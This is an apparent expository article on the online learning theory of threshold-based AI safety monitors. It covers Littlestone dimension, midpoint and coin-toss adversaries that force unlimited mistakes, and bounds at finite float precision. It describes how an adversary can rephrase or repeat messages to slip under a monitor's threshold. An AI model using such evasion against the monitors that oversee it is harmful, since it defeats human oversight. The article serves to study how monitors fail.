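# Thresholds on a Continuous Risk Score: Infinite Littlestone Dimension and Smoothed-Adversary Bounds

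## Learning a threshold one case at a time

Many safety monitors for AI systems flag a message when its risk score is at least some threshold θ. The score comes from a classifier or a probe (a small model that reads another model's internal activations). It usually lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more risk. One way to choose θ is to learn it from one message at a time. The monitor flags a message or lets it pass, a human reviewer reports whether it was harmful, and the monitor adjusts θ before the next message.

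Online learning theory studies predictions made one after another, with feedback in between. The number of errors a monitor makes when it learns a threshold this way depends almost entirely on where the messages come from. If they are independent draws from a fixed distribution, errors quickly become rare. If nothing constrains them, no learner can guarantee any fixed limit on its errors, even when a perfect threshold exists. Real streams of messages presumably fall somewhere between, and theorists model these cases with an opponent whose control over the messages is limited by some randomness.

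A monitor on a chat service might score every message, flag those at or above θ, and then receive the reviewer's verdict. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a similar monitor that applies a single threshold to the safety probability from an external verifier model. However, they set the threshold in advance on a batch of labelled examples, and they treat expert review of every output as an ideal that is not met in practice.

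### The protocol

Each round t has four steps:

1. A message arrives with risk score s_t.
2. The learner, meaning the procedure that runs the monitor, flags the message or lets it pass.
3. The reviewer reveals the label, harmful or harmless.
4. If the learner flagged a harmless message or passed a harmful one, that counts as one error. The learner may then update.

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) set out essentially this sequence. There is no separate training phase, so an error on the first message counts as much as an error on the millionth. The learner receives the label whether or not it flagged the message, which is easier for the learner than a review queue that holds only flagged messages and so would never reveal a miss. The protocol also gives misses and false alarms the same weight, which simplifies the mathematics but is hard to defend for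 a safety monitor.

The class consists of the threshold rules 1[s ≥ θ], which equal 1 (flag) when the score s is at least θ and 0 (pass) otherwise. The threshold θ can be any real number, so the class includes "flag everything" (θ = 0) and "flag nothing" (θ = 2, for example). The learner's performance is measured against these rules, but the learner doesn't have to follow one of them from round to round.

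Labels are *realizable* when some single threshold agrees with every label in the sequence. For a risk score, this means that every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one, which is a demanding condition. In the *agnostic* case, there may be no such threshold. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) interprets this case in two ways: either someone tampers with some of the labels, or nobody does and the labels don't follow any rule in the class. Both can happen to a monitor. A reviewer can mislabel a message, and a classifier can give a harmless chemistry question a higher score than a well-disguised request for a weapon.

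The *adversary* is whatever chooses the messages and labels. The analysis assumes nothing about these choices beyond the limits it states, so the adversary need not have any intent. An *oblivious* adversary fixes its choices in advance, while an *adaptive* one reacts to what has happened so far. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) uses the example of spam filtering, where a spammer can watch which emails get through and react. The difference matters only when the learner makes random choices, because an adversary that knows a deterministic learner's procedure can simulate it and write out the whole sequence in advance.

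Even under realizability, an adaptive adversary also need not choose a true threshold at the start. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, when describing a variant of their model, that it is enough for some rule to fit all the labels so far at every step.

### Counting errors and regret

A simple learner stores a, the highest score so far labeled harmless, and b, the lowest score so far labeled harmful. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1 and always puts its threshold halfway between them. Here are five rounds.

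| Round | Score | Learner's θ | Decision | Label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | flag | harmless | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | flag | harmful | no |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.76 | pass | harmful | yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.66 | pass | harmless | no |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | pass | harmful | yes |

After four rounds the labels are still realizable, since any θ above 0.62 and up to 0.70 fits all of them. The learner has made two errors, while the best threshold would have made none. Round 5 makes the labels unrealizable. No threshold can pass the 0.62 message and flag the 0.45 one, so every threshold gets at least one of the five wrong. A threshold of 0.66 makes only one error, missing the 0.45 message, and a threshold of 0.40 also makes only one, a false alarm on the 0.62 message.

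The learner's *regret* is the number of its errors minus the number made by the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. Here that is 3 − 1 = 2. It was also 2 after round 4, since the learner's extra error in round 5 came with an extra error for the best threshold. In symbols, write y_t = 1 for a harmful message and ŷ_t = 1 for a flag. The regret after T rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_t\neq y_t]\;-\;\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\ge\theta]\neq y_t\,\big].$$

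The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per message tends to zero. This only guarantees that the learner eventually does about as well as the best threshold. If that threshold gets 5% of messages wrong, the learner will also get about 5% wrong.

A stronger guarantee for realizable sequences is a *mistake bound*, a number of errors that the learner never exceeds on any realizable sequence, however long. Suppose the operator allows only eight candidate values of θ. A learner that follows an arbitrary candidate among those that still fit the labels eliminates at least one candidate with each error. Since one candidate always survives, it errs at most seven times. A better learner takes a majority vote among the surviving candidates. Each error then eliminates at least half of them, leaving at most four after the first error, two after the second and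 one after the third, so the learner errs at most three times. In general, this *halving* procedure makes at most log₂ N errors with N candidates. For the full class, where θ can be anywhere on the line, N is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

A mistake bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone remarks that an adversary can repeat one easy instance for as long as it likes before presenting instances the learner hasn't yet learned to classify. A monitor with a bound of three might go a year without an error and then make all three in an afternoon.

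In the agnostic case, an adversary that sees the learner's decision before choosing the label can force a regret of at least T/2, even if the only thresholds are "flag everything" and "flag nothing". The adversary always announces the opposite label, so the learner errs in all T rounds. The two thresholds disagree on every message, so one of them errs in at most T/2 rounds. Shalev-Shwartz credits this observation to Thomas Cover.

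The standard solution is to let the learner randomize. The adversary may know the learner's strategy and all earlier coin flips, but it must fix each label before seeing that round's flip. With N candidate rules and T rounds, some randomized learner then has expected regret of at most √(½ T ln N). For eight thresholds and 10,000 messages, this bound is about 102. Without the restriction, Cover's argument shows that the adversary can force a regret of 5,000.

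The restriction seems reasonable for a monitor, since whether a message is harmful doesn't depend on whether the monitor flagged it. The restriction would fail if the reviewer could see the flag and tended to react against it. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz impose the same condition in *Agnostic Online Learning* and describe it as common in the field.

### How rich is the class of thresholds?

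The number of rules in a class is a poor measure of how hard the class is to learn, because there are infinitely many thresholds but they hardly differ from one another. The *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970, instead measures how freely a class can label a set of points. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

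The VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, gives the proof in this form. The threshold 0.4 flags a score of 0.5 and the threshold 0.6 passes it, so the class produces both labels and shatters that point. For the two scores 0.3 and 0.7, thresholds can flag both, neither, or only 0.7. No threshold can flag 0.3 and pass 0.7, because a threshold that flags one score also flags every higher score. The same holds for any other pair, so the class shatters no set of two. On ten distinct scores, thresholds produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

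Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show that intervals on a line, which a monitor could use to flag only a middle band of scores, have VC dimension 2, and that axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. In these cases the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't true in general. They also give a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. VC dimension is important because of the theorem that a class is learnable from independent draws exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so they are about as easy to learn from independent draws as an infinite class can be.

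### When the messages are independent draws

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work out how many labelled messages are enough when each message is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, unknown to the learner, and the labels are realizable with true threshold θ*. They mark off a strip of scores on each side of θ*, each with probability ε. The chance that n draws all miss a given strip is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Once each strip contains a draw, any threshold that fits the labels lies within the strips and misclassifies a fresh message with probability at most ε. Whatever the distribution of scores, 369 labelled messages are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

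The expected number of errors along the way follows from a symmetry argument. After n labelled messages the learner knows how to treat every score up to a, the highest harmless one, and every score from b upwards, the lowest harmful one. Only the gap between them is uncertain, because only there do the surviving thresholds disagree. If the next message lands in the gap, it becomes either the highest harmless or the lowest harmful score among all n + 1. At most two messages can hold those positions, and with independent draws from one distribution the newest message is no likelier to hold one of them than any other. So the gap has an expected probability of at most 2/(n + 1). The halfway learner from the table errs only inside the gap, and its expected errors over T rounds are therefore at most

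$$2\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T\right)\le 2(1+\ln T).$$

Over a million messages that comes to fewer than 30 errors.

A learner that flags everything scoring above a does better still. It never misses a harmful message, because every harmful message scores above every harmless one. It errs only when a new harmless message scores higher than all the earlier harmless ones, which happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The expected number of false alarms in a million messages is therefore below 15. A real monitor shouldn't be expected to do this well, but the result gives an idea of how much the two assumptions, independent draws and a perfect threshold, help the learner.

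Errors can also grow logarithmically for classes other than thresholds. Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering*, prove that for any class of finite VC dimension d, a known prediction method called the one-inclusion graph algorithm makes on the order of d·log T errors in the realizable case. Their result holds both on average and with high probability. It covers every rule in the class at once, so it applies even if the target is chosen after the draws are known.

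Regret is much larger without realizability. Wu and colleagues report an earlier result by Lazaric and Munos that when scores are independent draws and an adversary picks the labels, regret grows like √(d·T·log T). For thresholds and a million messages, this is around 3,700, up to a constant factor. The regret per message still tends to zero as the number of messages grows.

All of these guarantees need the scores to be independent draws. The symmetry argument relies on this because it requires the newest message to be no more likely than the earlier ones to land in the gap. A user who rewords a request until it slips under the threshold deliberately breaks that condition. The gap may then have a tiny probability under past traffic and still receive every new message. What can a learner guarantee if each new score may depend on everything the learner has done so far?

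## How a worst-case sequence forces unlimited mistakes

If each new score may depend on everything the learner has done so far, the learner can't guarantee any limit on its errors, even when some threshold fits every label. The adversary's strategy is simple. It keeps track of the interval of thresholds that still fit the labels, and each round has four steps:

1. The adversary presents a message whose score is the midpoint of the interval.
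2. The learner flags the message or passes it.
3. The adversary gives the label the learner did not predict, so harmless after a flag and harmful after a pass.
4. The adversary keeps the half of the interval that fits the new label.

The interval starts as (0, 1], which contains every threshold above 0 and up to 1. A harmless label at score m rules out the thresholds at or below m, since those would have flagged the message. A harmful label rules out the thresholds above m. Half the interval remains either way, so the adversary can always play another round. Here are five rounds against a learner whose decisions are arbitrary.

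| Round | Thresholds still possible | Score | Decision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1] | 0.5 | flag | harmless |
| 2 | (0.5, 1] | 0.75 | pass | harmful |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.75] | 0.625 | pass | harmful |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.625] | 0.5625 | flag | harmless |
| 5 | (0.5625, 0.625] | 0.59375 | pass | harmful |

The learner has made five errors in five rounds, while any threshold above 0.5625 and up to 0.59375 would have made none. For example, a threshold of 0.58 passes the harmless messages at 0.5 and 0.5625 and flags the other three. After 20 rounds, the learner has made 20 errors, and the interval of error-free thresholds is about a millionth wide but still contains infinitely many thresholds.

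A cleverer learner does no better against this adversary. The halfway learner puts its threshold exactly on the midpoint, so it flags every message the adversary presents. The learner that flags everything above the highest harmless score also flags them all. The scores are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and every message is harmless, so each flag is a false alarm. Both learners make a million errors on a million messages, whereas on a million independent draws their expected errors were fewer than 30 and fewer than 15, respectively.

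If a learner passes everything below the lowest harmful score so far, an adversary can present 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, all harmful, and the learner misses every one. If the learner instead flags everything above the highest harmless score so far, its only errors are false alarms, but the adversary can force any number of them. The choice of rule therefore doesn't limit the number of errors, but it does determine their kind, which matters for a safety monitor.

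The strategy requires fine control of the scores. By round 20 the adversary has to hit an interval about two millionths wide, and even slight noise would usually push the score outside it. If scores are truly continuous, any score strictly inside the interval leaves thresholds on both sides, so the adversary doesn't need the exact midpoint. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) shows that when the adversary's precision is limited, splitting the interval into equal halves forces the longest run of errors.

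### The Littlestone tree

Littlestone's 1988 paper turned this kind of strategy into a measure of how hard a class of rules is to learn. The adversary's whole plan, including what it will present after each possible label, can be written in advance as a tree. Each node holds a case, which for a monitor is a score, and has two branches below it, one for each label. The tree is complete, meaning that every path from top to bottom passes through the same number of cases, and that number is the tree's depth.

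Such a tree is a *Littlestone tree* for a class if, for every path, some rule in the class labels every case on the path to match the branch taken. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the depth of its deepest Littlestone tree, or infinite if the class has Littlestone trees of every depth.

The tree for thresholds has 1/2 at the top. The harmful branch leads to 1/4 and the harmless branch to 3/4. The third level holds 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and level k holds the odd multiples of 1/2ᵏ. A tree of depth 3 has eight paths, and each path fits a different interval of thresholds 1/8 wide. For example, the path "1/2 harmful, 1/4 harmless, 3/8 harmful" fits every threshold above 1/4 and up to 3/8.

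The last score labelled harmful on a path is a threshold that fits that path (Gourdeau, 2023, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*). In the five rounds above, that score is 0.59375. If a path has no harmful labels, θ = 1 fits it.

The proof that the tree can have any depth uses a slightly stronger claim. For any interval of thresholds (a, b] with a < b and any depth d, there is a complete tree of depth d in which every path has a threshold from (a, b] that fits it.

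- For d = 0 there are no labels to fit, so any threshold in the interval will do.
- For larger d, put the midpoint m at the top. Every threshold in (a, m] flags m, and every threshold in (m, b] passes it. Both are intervals of the same kind as the original, so if the claim holds for depth d − 1, each of them has a tree of depth d − 1. Attach the tree for (a, m] to the harmful branch and the tree for (m, b] to the harmless branch. The result has depth d.

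By induction the claim holds for every d, and the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite.

The VC dimension of the same class is only 1. The two measures differ because the second case in a Littlestone tree may depend on the first label. Thresholds can't shatter two scores because no threshold flags the lower score and passes the higher one. The tree doesn't require that combination, because the score after 1/2 is lower if the first label was harmful and higher if it was harmless, which leaves both labels possible. A shattered set corresponds to a tree in which all nodes on a level hold the same case. Littlestone concluded from this that his dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension.

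An infinite class can have a small Littlestone dimension, so the infinite number of thresholds does not by itself explain the unlimited mistakes. In Gourdeau's example, each rule flags exactly one value and passes everything else. A learner can pass every message until it makes its first error, which reveals the rule, so the class has Littlestone dimension 1. Thresholds are different because the surviving interval is a smaller copy of the original problem, whatever labels have arrived.

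A worst-case sequence can force unlimited mistakes unless the number of thresholds is finite. For a finite number, the Littlestone dimension is the base-2 logarithm of that number, rounded down (Daga and Ramu, 2026, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*). For the eight candidate thresholds considered earlier, the dimension is 3, which is also the most errors the halving procedure can make.

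### Littlestone's theorem

Littlestone proved that the best possible mistake bound for a class equals its Littlestone dimension. The proof has two directions.

The adversary forces d errors with a tree of depth d. It presents the case at the top, gives the label the learner didn't predict, follows that label's branch down, and repeats until it reaches the bottom. Some rule fits all the labels it has given. The midpoint strategy is this procedure applied to the tree for thresholds.

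The second direction needs a learner that never makes more than d errors. Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* is such a learner. It keeps all the rules that fit the labels so far. When a new case arrives, it divides these rules into those that flag the case and those that pass it, then predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension.

Suppose the surviving rules have dimension d. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining a tree of depth d for each group under the new case would give a tree of depth d + 1 for the surviving rules. So at least one group has dimension d − 1 or less. When the learner errs, the group that disagreed with its prediction survives. That group's dimension is no larger than the other's, so each error lowers the dimension by at least one. Once the dimension reaches zero, only one rule is left and the learner can make no more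 errors.

This algorithm resembles halving, which predicts by majority vote, but the two can disagree. Littlestone illustrates this with nine rules and eight cases. Each of the first five rules flags only the case with the same number. The other four rules all flag case 6, and between them they give every combination of labels to cases 7 and 8. If case 6 comes first, halving does not flag it, because the rules vote five to four against. If that prediction is wrong, the four remaining rules allow two more errors, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm flags case 6, because the group of four has dimension 2 and the group of five has dimension 1. If that prediction is wrong, it can make only one more error, so its total never exceeds two.

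An intuitive strategy can also make more errors than necessary on classes close to thresholds. One such strategy for learning a band of scores is to wait for the first harmful message and then search for each end of the band separately. Daga and Ramu show that on seven possible scores, an adversary can force this learner to make five errors, while an optimal learner makes at most four.

Littlestone stated his theorem for finite classes, and Ben-David and colleagues stated it for any class of finite dimension. The Standard Optimal Algorithm doesn't help with thresholds on a continuum. Whenever a score falls strictly between the highest harmless and the lowest harmful score so far, the surviving thresholds that label it harmless and those that label it harmful both have infinite dimension, so comparing their dimensions gives a tie. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case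 Online Classification*, call thresholds arguably the simplest class and present their failure here as a reason to look for weaker demands on the learner or the adversary.

### Randomizing or hiding the threshold

So far the adversary has chosen each label after seeing the learner's decision. An operator might hope to prevent this by keeping the threshold secret, or by flagging at random when a score is close to it. Randomization helped against Cover's adversary, which had to see each decision before choosing the label.

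With a continuum of thresholds, the adversary doesn't need any information about the learner. It can choose each label by tossing a fair coin. As before, each score is the midpoint of the current interval, but the coin now determines which half remains. The coin toss in round t is independent of everything the learner has seen when it makes its decision, so that decision is wrong with probability 1/2. Over T rounds, any learner therefore makes T/2 errors in expectation. The labels still follow a path down the tree, so some threshold makes no errors.

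The errors are distributed exactly like independent fair coin tosses, so the total is unlikely to fall far below half the number of rounds. In 1,000 rounds, the expected number of errors is 500, and the chance of fewer than 450 is below 0.1%.

Because nothing in the sequence depends on the learner, the adversary can toss all the coins before the first message. The T/2 is an average over all 2ᵀ possible coin sequences, so for any given learner at least one of them produces T/2 or more expected errors. An oblivious adversary that knows the learner's procedure could choose that sequence in advance. Ben-David and colleagues use the same averaging argument to conclude that, for any class of Littlestone dimension d, an adversary can force a randomized learner to make at least d/2 expected errors. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) develops a version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm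 that is optimal for randomized learners. Randomization can therefore at best halve the mistake bound, which remains infinite for thresholds.

The coin tosses are equivalent to picking a true threshold θ* uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and labeling every message according to it. A message at 1/2 is harmful if θ* is at most 1/2, which means the first binary digit of θ* is 0. The label at the next midpoint gives the second digit, and so on. To predict each label, the learner must therefore guess the next digit of θ*. The digits of a uniformly random number are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no learner can guess correctly more than half the time on average.

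In this version, the threshold is fixed and every label is correct. If the scores were also independent and uniform, the expected number of errors would grow only logarithmically. The faster growth here comes entirely from which scores arrive.

Two changes to the protocol would limit the learner's mistakes. If it could see all T scores before its first decision, it would need to distinguish only T + 1 groups of thresholds, because thresholds between the same two neighbouring scores behave identically. Halving would then make at most nine errors on 1,000 messages. If the learner could also choose the order, as when it works through a stored backlog, it would make at most one error. It would start with the highest score and flag each message until it reached a harmless one, and every message below that must be harmless too. Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024), in *The Dimension of Self-Directed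 Learning*, prove the same one-error bound for every class of VC dimension 1 when the learner chooses the order of a finite set of cases. A live monitor can do neither, because it must act on each message as it comes in.

### When no threshold fits every label

Real labels will probably not fit any threshold perfectly, and then the relevant measure is regret. Ben-David and colleagues showed that Littlestone dimension governs regret as well. For a class of finite dimension L, they give a randomized learner whose expected regret over T rounds is at most

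$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,L\,T\ln T},$$

and they prove that no learner can guarantee less than √(LT/8). Both results assume that the adversary fixes each label before it sees the learner's decision. The two bounds differ by a factor that grows only like √(ln T). Montasser and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Alon, Ben-Eliezer and others with closing that gap up to a constant.

The learner is built on *Hedge*, an algorithm that keeps a weight on each of finitely many rules, lowers a rule's weight when the rule errs, and predicts with a rule drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Hedge achieves the earlier regret bound of √(½ T ln N) for N rules. It can't be applied directly to an infinite class, so Ben-David and colleagues replace the class with a finite set of stand-ins.

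If a rule in the class produces the labels, the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L mistakes in T rounds. Running the algorithm on those labels and reversing its prediction in the rounds where it errs therefore reproduces the rule's decisions exactly. Those rounds aren't known in advance, but one stand-in for every possible choice of at most L rounds is enough. There are roughly Tᴸ such choices, and putting N = Tᴸ into Hedge's bound gives the formula above.

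For the lower bound, the adversary divides the T rounds into L equal blocks. In each block it repeats a single case from a Littlestone tree and labels it by a fair coin flip each time. On average, the learner is wrong half the time. But the flips in a block rarely split evenly, so always predicting the block's more common label is right more than half the time. At the end of the block, the adversary moves down the branch for that label. Some rule in the class agrees with the more common label in every block, and on average it makes at least √(LT/8) fewer mistakes than the learner.

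With eight candidate thresholds and 10,000 messages, this lower bound is about 61. The best upper bound here is the 102 mentioned earlier, which comes from applying Hedge directly to the eight thresholds. The unavoidable regret is therefore between about 61 and 102, or at most about 1% of the messages.

With a continuum of thresholds, the adversary can use a new score every round, and the coin-flip sequence forces an expected regret of T/2. It can't force more, because a learner that ignores the scores and flags each message by coin toss expects exactly T/2 errors on any sequence, so its regret is at most T/2. Learning a threshold therefore gives no better worst-case guarantee than tossing a coin.

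Random labelling errors harm the learner much less than errors chosen by an adversary. Ben-David and colleagues also study reviewers who mislabel each message independently with probability at most γ, where γ is below 1/2 and known to the learner. They show that, for a class of N rules, the learner's expected number of errors, measured against the correct labels, is at most ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))). With eight thresholds and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, this bound is about five errors, however many messages arrive. The reviewer would make about 1,000 errors over 10,000 messages. But the bound grows with the number of thresholds, so it gives no finite limit for a continuum of them.

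### Finitely many errors without a bound

If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no single number bounds the learner's errors across all sequences. The learner might still stop making errors eventually on each sequence, after 10 on one and 10,000 on another. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this case from one in which the learner keeps making errors forever, and thresholds provide an example of both.

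The first example is a monitor that flags an account when it has made at least t suspicious requests, where t can be any positive whole number. The score is this number of requests, which has no upper limit. This class has infinite Littlestone dimension because repeatedly halving the range of thresholds from 1 to 2ᵈ gives a tree of depth d, for any d.

Nevertheless, a learner can guarantee that it makes only finitely many errors. It passes every account until the first harmful one appears, which is its first error. If that account has 1,000 requests, t can be at most 1,000, so only 1,000 thresholds remain, and halving makes at most nine more errors. If the account has a million requests, halving makes at most 19 more. The adversary can force as many errors as it likes by starting high enough, but the first harmful score it chooses limits the number of errors that follow.

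When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the adversary has no such limit, because it can always divide the interval of thresholds consistent with the labels so far.

Bousquet and colleagues describe the difference using Littlestone trees. Whole-number thresholds have trees of every finite depth but no infinite tree. Thresholds on the real line do have one, because the midpoint tree can continue forever. The paper proves that, for any class, the adversary can force an error in every round if an infinite Littlestone tree exists, and otherwise some learner makes only finitely many errors on every realizable sequence.

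The adversary's side of the proof is the usual walk down the tree. For the learner's side, Bousquet and colleagues set up a game in which one player names cases, the other names labels, and the second player wins once no rule in the class fits all the labels named. A theorem of Gale and Stewart on infinite games guarantees that exactly one player has a winning strategy, and if the class has no infinite tree, the second player has one. The learner predicts the opposite of the label that strategy would name, and advances the game only when its prediction is wrong. If it made enough mistakes, the second player would win, and no rule would fit the labels. This cannot happen on a realizable sequence, so the mistakes must stop.

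Bousquet and colleagues use the looser sense of "realizable" mentioned earlier, in which the rule that fits the labels may change from round to round. Under this definition, an infinite sequence may have no single threshold that fits all of it. Suppose a message at 0.5 is harmless, and messages at 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.5, are all harmful. Each finite part of the sequence fits some threshold, but a threshold for the whole sequence would have to be above 0.5 and no higher than any of the harmful scores, which is impossible because those scores get arbitrarily close to 0.5.

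The adversary can force unlimited mistakes without this loophole. The random threshold θ* is fixed from the start and agrees with every label, yet with probability 1 any learner errs in about half of all rounds.

The infinite tree also affects learning when the messages are independent draws, but much more mildly. For whole-number thresholds, Bousquet and colleagues show that some learner's error rate falls exponentially with the number n of labelled examples, at a speed that depends on the distribution. For thresholds on the real line, every learner has some distribution for which its error rate falls no faster than in proportion to 1/n, the rate that the halfway learner already achieves.

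## Which score monitors are affected, and what finite precision changes

So far the adversary has picked scores directly. A real monitor receives messages, and a classifier turns each message x into a score s(x). The Littlestone dimension is still infinite whenever the possible messages have infinitely many different scores.

### From scores to monitors

Fix the scoring function s, and let S be the set of scores that at least one message attains. The monitor's rules are 1[s(x) ≥ θ], one for each threshold θ. These rules, applied to messages, have exactly the same Littlestone dimension as thresholds applied to the numbers in S. The proof converts trees in both directions:

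- Take a Littlestone tree of messages and replace each message with its score. A rule looks at a message only through its score, so the threshold that fitted a path before still fits it.
- Take a Littlestone tree of scores from S and replace each score with any message that attains it. Again the same thresholds fit the same paths.

Any seven distinct scores form a Littlestone tree of depth 3, with the fourth-lowest at the top, the second- and sixth-lowest below it, and the other four at the bottom. The same construction needs 2ᵈ − 1 distinct scores for depth d. If the set S of attainable scores is infinite, it contains that many for every d, so the dimension is infinite, even if S leaves large parts of the range from 0 to 1 empty.

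The argument doesn't depend on how s works, so it applies to both a keyword counter with an unlimited count and a probe on a large language model. Recalibrating the score with a strictly increasing function doesn't help, because it preserves the order of the messages and therefore every tree. Rounding does help, because it makes some different scores equal.

Retraining the classifier along with the threshold can't lower the worst-case number of mistakes on sequences that the old score already separated. A learner that retrains chooses among rules 1[s_w(x) ≥ θ], where w stands for the classifier's weights. This class contains all the original rules, since the learner could leave w unchanged, and Daga and Ramu note as a standard fact that enlarging a class never lowers its Littlestone dimension. Retraining may well produce a better score, though, with fewer harmful messages scored below harmless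 ones.

### Does this hit every score monitor?

The class of threshold rules on a continuous score is open to unlimited forced mistakes, but a particular monitor is exposed only if it learns its threshold from feedback, messages are available at nearly any score, and labels near the boundary can take either value.

Many monitors don't learn from feedback. The one that Schirmer and colleagues tested gets its threshold from a labelled batch before deployment, so Littlestone's theorem doesn't apply to it. But a user who finds one harmful message that passes a fixed threshold can send it a thousand times, and the monitor will miss it every time, whereas a learner that updates after each label would miss it once. Monitors that an operator retunes every week from reviewed messages fall in between, because an adversary can repeat a successful message until the next update.

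It is harder to judge whether the adversary would have the messages it needs. The midpoint adversary needs a message whose score lies in the interval of thresholds still open, which is about a millionth wide after 20 rounds. There are far more than a million possible messages, so a suitable one may well exist. Finding it is harder, because changing a word makes the score jump, and someone who sees only whether a message was blocked has little information to guide the search.

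The coin-toss adversary doesn't need to see the monitor's decisions, but the learner must be unable to tell in advance which side of the true threshold a score falls on, and the labels must all turn out to fit a single threshold exactly. Real labels near the boundary probably do go either way, but because harmful and harmless messages receive the same scores. If so, no threshold fits all the labels, and the relevant measure is regret rather than a mistake bound.

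### Counting mistakes at finite precision

A computer stores a score in a fixed number of bits, so the set of attainable scores is finite. With n distinct scores there are n + 1 threshold rules, one for each place to cut the ordered list, including the two ends. The worst case is exactly ⌊log₂(n + 1)⌋ mistakes, where the brackets mean rounding down.

To see why, suppose c thresholds still fit the labels. They are neighbours in the ordered list, and any new score that divides them leaves a lower group of a thresholds and an upper group of c − a. The adversary gains one mistake now and must be able to continue in whichever group survives. Writing L(c) for the number of mistakes it can force,

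$$L(1)=0,\qquad L(c)=1+\max_{1\le a<c}\min\{L(a),\,L(c-a)\}.$$

The adversary does best by splitting as evenly as possible, so each doubling of c adds one mistake, and L(c) = ⌊log₂ c⌋. Daga and Ramu give this proof and credit the result to Wolfgang Maass and György Turán, who proved it for a fixed list of points. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, state the same kind of recursion for any finite class and note that for an infinite class it may never get down to a single rule.

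The halving procedure achieves this number, and for thresholds it amounts to binary search. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) describes it for a domain of 2ᵈ points, where it makes at most d mistakes.

Non-negative floating-point numbers sort in the same order as their bit patterns read as whole numbers, so the number of possible scores from 0 to 1 is one more than the whole number for 1.0. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, that whole number is 127 × 2²³, which gives 1,065,353,217 scores. The table also includes bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, and the 64-bit float64.

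| Score format | Distinct scores | Worst-case mistakes | Expected mistakes, best randomized learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Two decimals, 0.00 to 1.00 | 101 | 6 | 3.3 |
| bfloat16, 0 to 1 | 16,257 | 13 | 7.0 |
| float32, 0 to 1 | 1,065,353,217 | 29 | 15.0 |
| float64, 0 to 1 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 31.0 |

The number of mistakes is unlimited for a continuous score, but in float32 it is at most 29 over the monitor's whole life. The limit may be lower for a particular classifier, since it may not produce every value its format allows.

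The last column is for learners that flip coins the adversary can't predict. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, proved that the lowest expected number of mistakes is half the largest average path length of any Littlestone tree. The tree's paths may differ in length, and the average is over a random walk that picks each branch by a fair coin. Daga and Ramu worked out the value for thresholds. It is half of log₂ c when c is a power of two, and it changes linearly between powers of two. There are almost 2³⁰ float32 thresholds, so the expected number of mistakes is almost 15. This is slightly more than half the deterministic count of 29 because that count is rounded down.

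The bound of 29 depends on searching the list of attainable scores rather than the interval from 0 to 1. Floating-point numbers are denser near zero, and half of the float32 scores are below 10⁻¹⁹. The halfway learner from the first section puts its threshold at the numerical midpoint, so an adversary can force about 150 misses by presenting harmful messages just under 1/2, then just under 1/4, and so on down to the smallest positive number. A learner can avoid this by averaging bit patterns instead of values. An operator can also avoid it by ruling out very low thresholds. For example, there are only about 8.4 million float32 scores between 0.5 and 1, and the worst case in that range is 23 mistakes.

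Binary search also requires a score's position in the list, not just how it compares with earlier scores. Bun and colleagues describe thresholds on encrypted numbers, where a learner with limited computing power can only find out which of two numbers is larger. The adversary works inwards from both ends of the list, choosing at random between the next case from the bottom and the next from the top. Each new case lies between all the earlier harmless ones and all the earlier harmful ones, so the learner can't tell which end it came from. A learner that could see the scores would be able to tell, since one case scores 0.01 and the other 0.99. A monitor that only ranks messages against each other would be in the same position as the learner with encrypted numbers.

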